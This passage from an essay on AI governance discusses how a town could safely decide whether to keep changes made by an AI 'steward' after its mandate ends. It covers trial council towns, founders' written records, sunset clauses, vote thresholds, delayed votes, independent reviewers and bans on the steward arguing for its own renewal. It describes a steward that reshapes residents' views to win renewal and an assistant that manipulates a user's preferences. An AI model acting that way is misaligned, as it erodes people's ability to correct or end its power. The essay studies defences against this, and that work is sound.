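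Medical researchers face a similar problem with patients who get the older treatment in a trial. They usually justify giving it by uncertainty about which treatment is better, but that justification fails if one proves clearly superior. Suppose that by the tenth year the steward's clinics prevent 2 deaths a year for every 1,000 people. Keeping those clinics out of a council town of 10,000 until the thirtieth year would allow about 400 preventable deaths. The comparison can't justify those deaths, and it doesn't require withholding the clinics. The vote is about councils, so every town could have the clinics while some kept control of their own land and budgets. The problem remains for benefits that come from the steward's allocation of land and budgets, such as cheaper housing.

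Consent solves part of the problem. Adults in a council town could vote to stay outside, and could move away if they changed their minds, but children born there would not have agreed to anything. Children in the steward's towns also lose political control without being asked. Nussbaum's list includes political control among the things everybody is owed, and only the council towns kept it. The vote is supposed to decide, among other things, which group is missing out.

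Towns could also have the right to switch between the council and the steward every few years. Switching would gradually shrink the comparison, but it would also provide evidence. If eight of ten council towns joined the steward after watching its towns for a decade, while none of the steward's towns used an equally easy right to leave, that would be strong evidence for the allocation. Towns would need a real right to leave, because if they could only join, the steward's share would grow whatever people thought of it.

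### What the founders wrote down

Records made before the steward takes office can preserve the other baseline, the values people held before the mandate. A poll showing that 65 of 100 adults wanted the councils would help, but it would be more useful to record why they wanted them and what would change their minds. One founder might write that she could accept the steward if rents fell by a fifth and an ordinary resident could still stop a bad road. Suppose that thirty years later, rents have fallen by a third and no resident has stopped a road since the second year. Residents could then see from her record that the steward had met one of her conditions and failed the other. Founders should also say what they mean by phrases like "having a say", since the meaning can shift over thirty years.

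These records should inform the vote but not decide it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up content with fast food. Her first request is good evidence that something went wrong. But the founders could resemble Derek, whose AI kept him working at poetry because his original self had wanted it.

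Recording all this would cost little compared with maintaining council towns. The main danger is tampering, because people often accept a false record of their own opinions. Copies should therefore be stored in many places the steward doesn't control, including some abroad, and the founders should keep their own. The steward should not help write the questions or interpret the answers.

### Changes that lapse unless people renew them

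A society also has to decide what happens if nobody acts when the mandate ends. Legislators have long faced this question with sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default, but that the difference is large because passing any law takes so much effort. If lawmakers deadlock, a temporary law expires while a permanent one stays in force. Underhill and Ayres add that a sunset clause puts the burden of persuasion on those who want renewal.

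The evidence on whether sunset clauses end laws is mixed. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, find them remarkably ineffective in emergency laws. Sixteen sections of the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law of 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed the act several times after very little evaluation. Congress did let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws he studied from Israel's parliament had expired. Some laws presumably expire because the problem they dealt with has gone away, so this doesn't show that legislators often end a policy that people have come to rely on.

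Experiments suggest that giving a policy an end date can help it last. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked Jewish Israelis whether they would allow the security service to use physical measures in interrogations. People were more willing to approve this as a temporary measure when it was presented as a compromise. They were also more willing to extend such a policy if it was already in force than to approve it as a new one. Some legal scholars call this combination the sunset paradox, because an end date makes it easier to start a policy, which is then easier to continue.

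Underhill and Ayres found a weaker effect on approval. They showed 1,639 American adults proposed laws with or without a sunset clause, and the clause made no difference to support overall. But it made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, and more confident that a future Congress would change a law that didn't work. A steward's founders could be overconfident in the same way, and hand over more power because they trust the vote at the end.

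*Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a summary of research on the subject, describes how this can become a deliberate strategy. A temporary law can change social norms while it is in force, so lawmakers can pass a series of short extensions, each meeting less resistance than a permanent law would have met at the start. The sunset clause makes this strategy, called soft entrenchment, possible.

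In the town, the default would not matter if 80 of 100 adults voted to keep the allocation, but it would if many stayed at home. Suppose 60 people vote, 45 of them to keep it. If ending the allocation takes a majority of all adults, it continues, because only 15 voted against it. If keeping it takes a majority of all adults, it lapses, because 45 is less than half of 100. Under the second rule, indifference counts in favor of going back, which seems right for a power that the society only lent.

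But people have to be able to live with a lapse. If the allocation ended and no council existed, nobody could approve a house or pay a bus driver, and voters would renew the allocation out of fear. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary of research on American states, concludes that sunset laws work when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is an active choice. (Its estimate that they raised income per head by about 27 per cent within ten years deserves caution, since the effect shrinks meaningfully when the researchers leave out poorly matched states.) To make expiry credible, the town would have to elect the new council before the vote, so that it could start work the next morning.

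Underhill and Ayres also discuss conditional sunsets, in which a law expires unless an evaluation shows that it works. A good evaluation can either keep the law in force automatically or only allow legislators to renew it. The second version suits a steward better, because residents would keep the right to refuse an allocation that had passed every test. Either version gives the steward a reason to perform well on whatever the evaluators measure, so the founders should have them measure residents' ability to change decisions.

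### Majorities and repeated votes

Requiring a two-thirds majority would not change the outcome of an 80 to 20 vote. It would help in towns where the steward had changed fewer people, but it would also give a vote-seeking steward a reason to change more people. A high threshold mainly protects against a narrow and possibly accidental majority.

The founders should also avoid putting everything to a single vote. If residents have to accept or reject the steward's work as a whole, they might accept the abolition of the councils to keep cheap housing and good buses. Separate questions would let them keep the bus timetable and bring back the councils.

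The American constitution has long required repeated votes on the army by limiting its funding to two years at a time. According to Gersen, Alexander Hamilton argued that this limit would make legislators reconsider the army regularly and vote on it in front of their constituents, and that the opposition could warn the public each time. Gersen doubts that this always works, since legislators may examine a renewal less carefully than a new law.

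The United Kingdom's Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in about four days in March 2020, shows how such votes can work. The Act was to expire after two years, but every six months members also voted on whether its temporary provisions "should not yet expire". If they had rejected the motion, ministers would have had 21 days to end the provisions. In a foreword to the work by Molloy and colleagues, Philip Norton, a member of the House of Lords, warns that debates on continuing such laws can be short and poorly attended. American states had a similar experience with regular reviews of public agencies. According to the Archbridge Institute, the first reviews may have eliminated the weakest agencies, after which the others learned how to survive the reviews.

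A second vote adds little if the same influences still affect the voters. Suppose the allocation continues only if the town votes for it twice, and the two votes are independent. A worse allocation with a 30 per cent chance of being kept at each vote would pass both only 9 per cent of the time. With an 85 per cent chance at each vote, it would pass both 72 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for a better allocation with a 90 per cent chance at each vote. The votes would not really be independent, though, because most of the same people would be making the same mistakes.

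Waiting would help more. If the second vote took place four years after the steward left office, most of the effect of its last conversations with residents would probably have faded, and people who had given up on the councils would have had time to want them again. Suppose this lowered the chance of keeping a worse allocation to 50 per cent, while a better one still passed 90 per cent of the time. On its own, a later vote to keep the allocation would then raise the probability that it was better from 50 to 64 per cent. In the meantime, a human office could run the town using the steward's rules.

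Voting should not stop as soon as the steward wins once. If a steward had a 30 per cent chance of winning each vote and could keep asking until it got a yes, it would succeed within three independent votes about 66 per cent of the time.

### Who may advise the voters

Residents deciding on the allocation will want to know whether a council could afford the buses, and the steward knows most about this. Molloy and colleagues recommend that laws with sunset clauses require an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature before it votes. Texas has a permanent commission for this purpose. According to Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), it reviews state agencies, holds public hearings and recommends whether to keep, reform or abolish each one. An agency ends automatically unless lawmakers act. The commission reviewed 13 state bodies in the 2024–25 cycle, and the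 legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations.

A reviewer for the town would need her own traffic counts and copy of the accounts. If she relied on the steward's figures, her report would mostly repeat the steward's assessment of itself. Her budget should be fixed for the whole term so that the steward can't reduce it after a critical report. Over thirty years the town would also need several reviewers, and the later ones might have gone to the steward's schools. The town could recruit some reviewers from the council towns, who would have had a different upbringing but could be biased in favour of councils. It would be sensible to publish the reviewers' disagreements.

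The founders could also limit how the steward may persuade people. They could forbid it to argue about its own renewal or the merits of councils at any time during the mandate. A ban on all influence would permit almost nothing, as the strictest objectives for AI systems did. Inspectors could check the narrower rule fairly easily, because any such conversation would break it, whether or not it was manipulative. A second rule could stop the steward from opening parks or cutting rents in the year before the vote unless it had announced the date of the change long before.

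Such limits would deprive voters of some true and useful information. If a restored council would bankrupt the bus service, the steward should be able to tell the reviewer, who could check the figures and publish them alongside the case for the councils. Residents could put written questions to the steward on the same terms. The limits would not change what people learned at school or got used to at home, so they would work best together with the trial and the council towns.

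### When strict rules discard good reforms

All these safeguards make it harder to keep a steward's changes, including the good ones. Underhill and Ayres mention that sunset clauses can create instability and reverse policies that people have come to rely on. A family that built a house on the steward's lease would be hit hard by such a reversal. Whether a safeguard is worth these drawbacks depends partly on whether it helps the town distinguish good allocations from bad ones or only makes it reject more of both.

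Suppose 100 towns have a better allocation and 100 have a worse one, and reshaping has raised the chance of keeping a worse one to 85 per cent. Suppose also that requiring a two-thirds majority would lower the chance of keeping either kind by 30 percentage points, while a trial return, a reviewer and a delayed vote would together lower it by 15 points for a better allocation and 45 for a worse one.

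| Rule | Better allocations lost | Worse allocations kept | Probability that a kept allocation is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 10 | 85 | 51% |
| Two-thirds majority | 40 | 55 | 52% |
| Simple majority with trial, reviewer and delay | 25 | 40 | 65% |

Each of the two stricter rules rejects 85 of the 200 allocations. Compared with a simple majority alone, the two-thirds rule rejects 30 more good allocations and 30 more bad ones, so it is worthwhile only if wrongly keeping an allocation does more harm than wrongly reversing one. The rule with the trial, reviewer and delay rejects 15 more good allocations and 45 more bad ones. Leaving aside the burden of these safeguards, they are worthwhile unless wrongly reversing an allocation does more than three times as much harm as wrongly keeping one.

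The harm from each mistake depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the town loses 2 points for each year under the worse arrangement and 6 points each time it switches. If it wrongly restores its councils and changes its mind after four years, it loses 8 points from poorer government and 12 from switching twice, for a total of 20. If it wrongly keeps the allocation and corrects this after four years, the mistake loses it only 8 points, because it would have had to switch once anyway. Wrongly restoring the councils is then two and a half times as harmful, which is enough to rule out the two-thirds requirement but not the trial, reviewer and delay.

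Soft entrenchment makes the town less likely to correct a mistaken decision to keep the allocation. After another thirty years, hardly anyone would remember a council, and the loss would have reached 60 points. A mistaken return to the councils would probably be easier to notice, because many residents would remember the steward's punctual buses. This difference favours strict rules for the councils, provided the town can bring the allocation back.

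Other changes need a different rule. If the steward has introduced a vaccine, letting it lapse for four years while the town decided could cause deaths that no later vote could reverse, and few residents would need a trial to know that they preferred being healthy. The founders should therefore say in advance which of the steward's changes will lapse, such as those to land and budgets, and which will continue until residents vote to end them, such as the vaccine.
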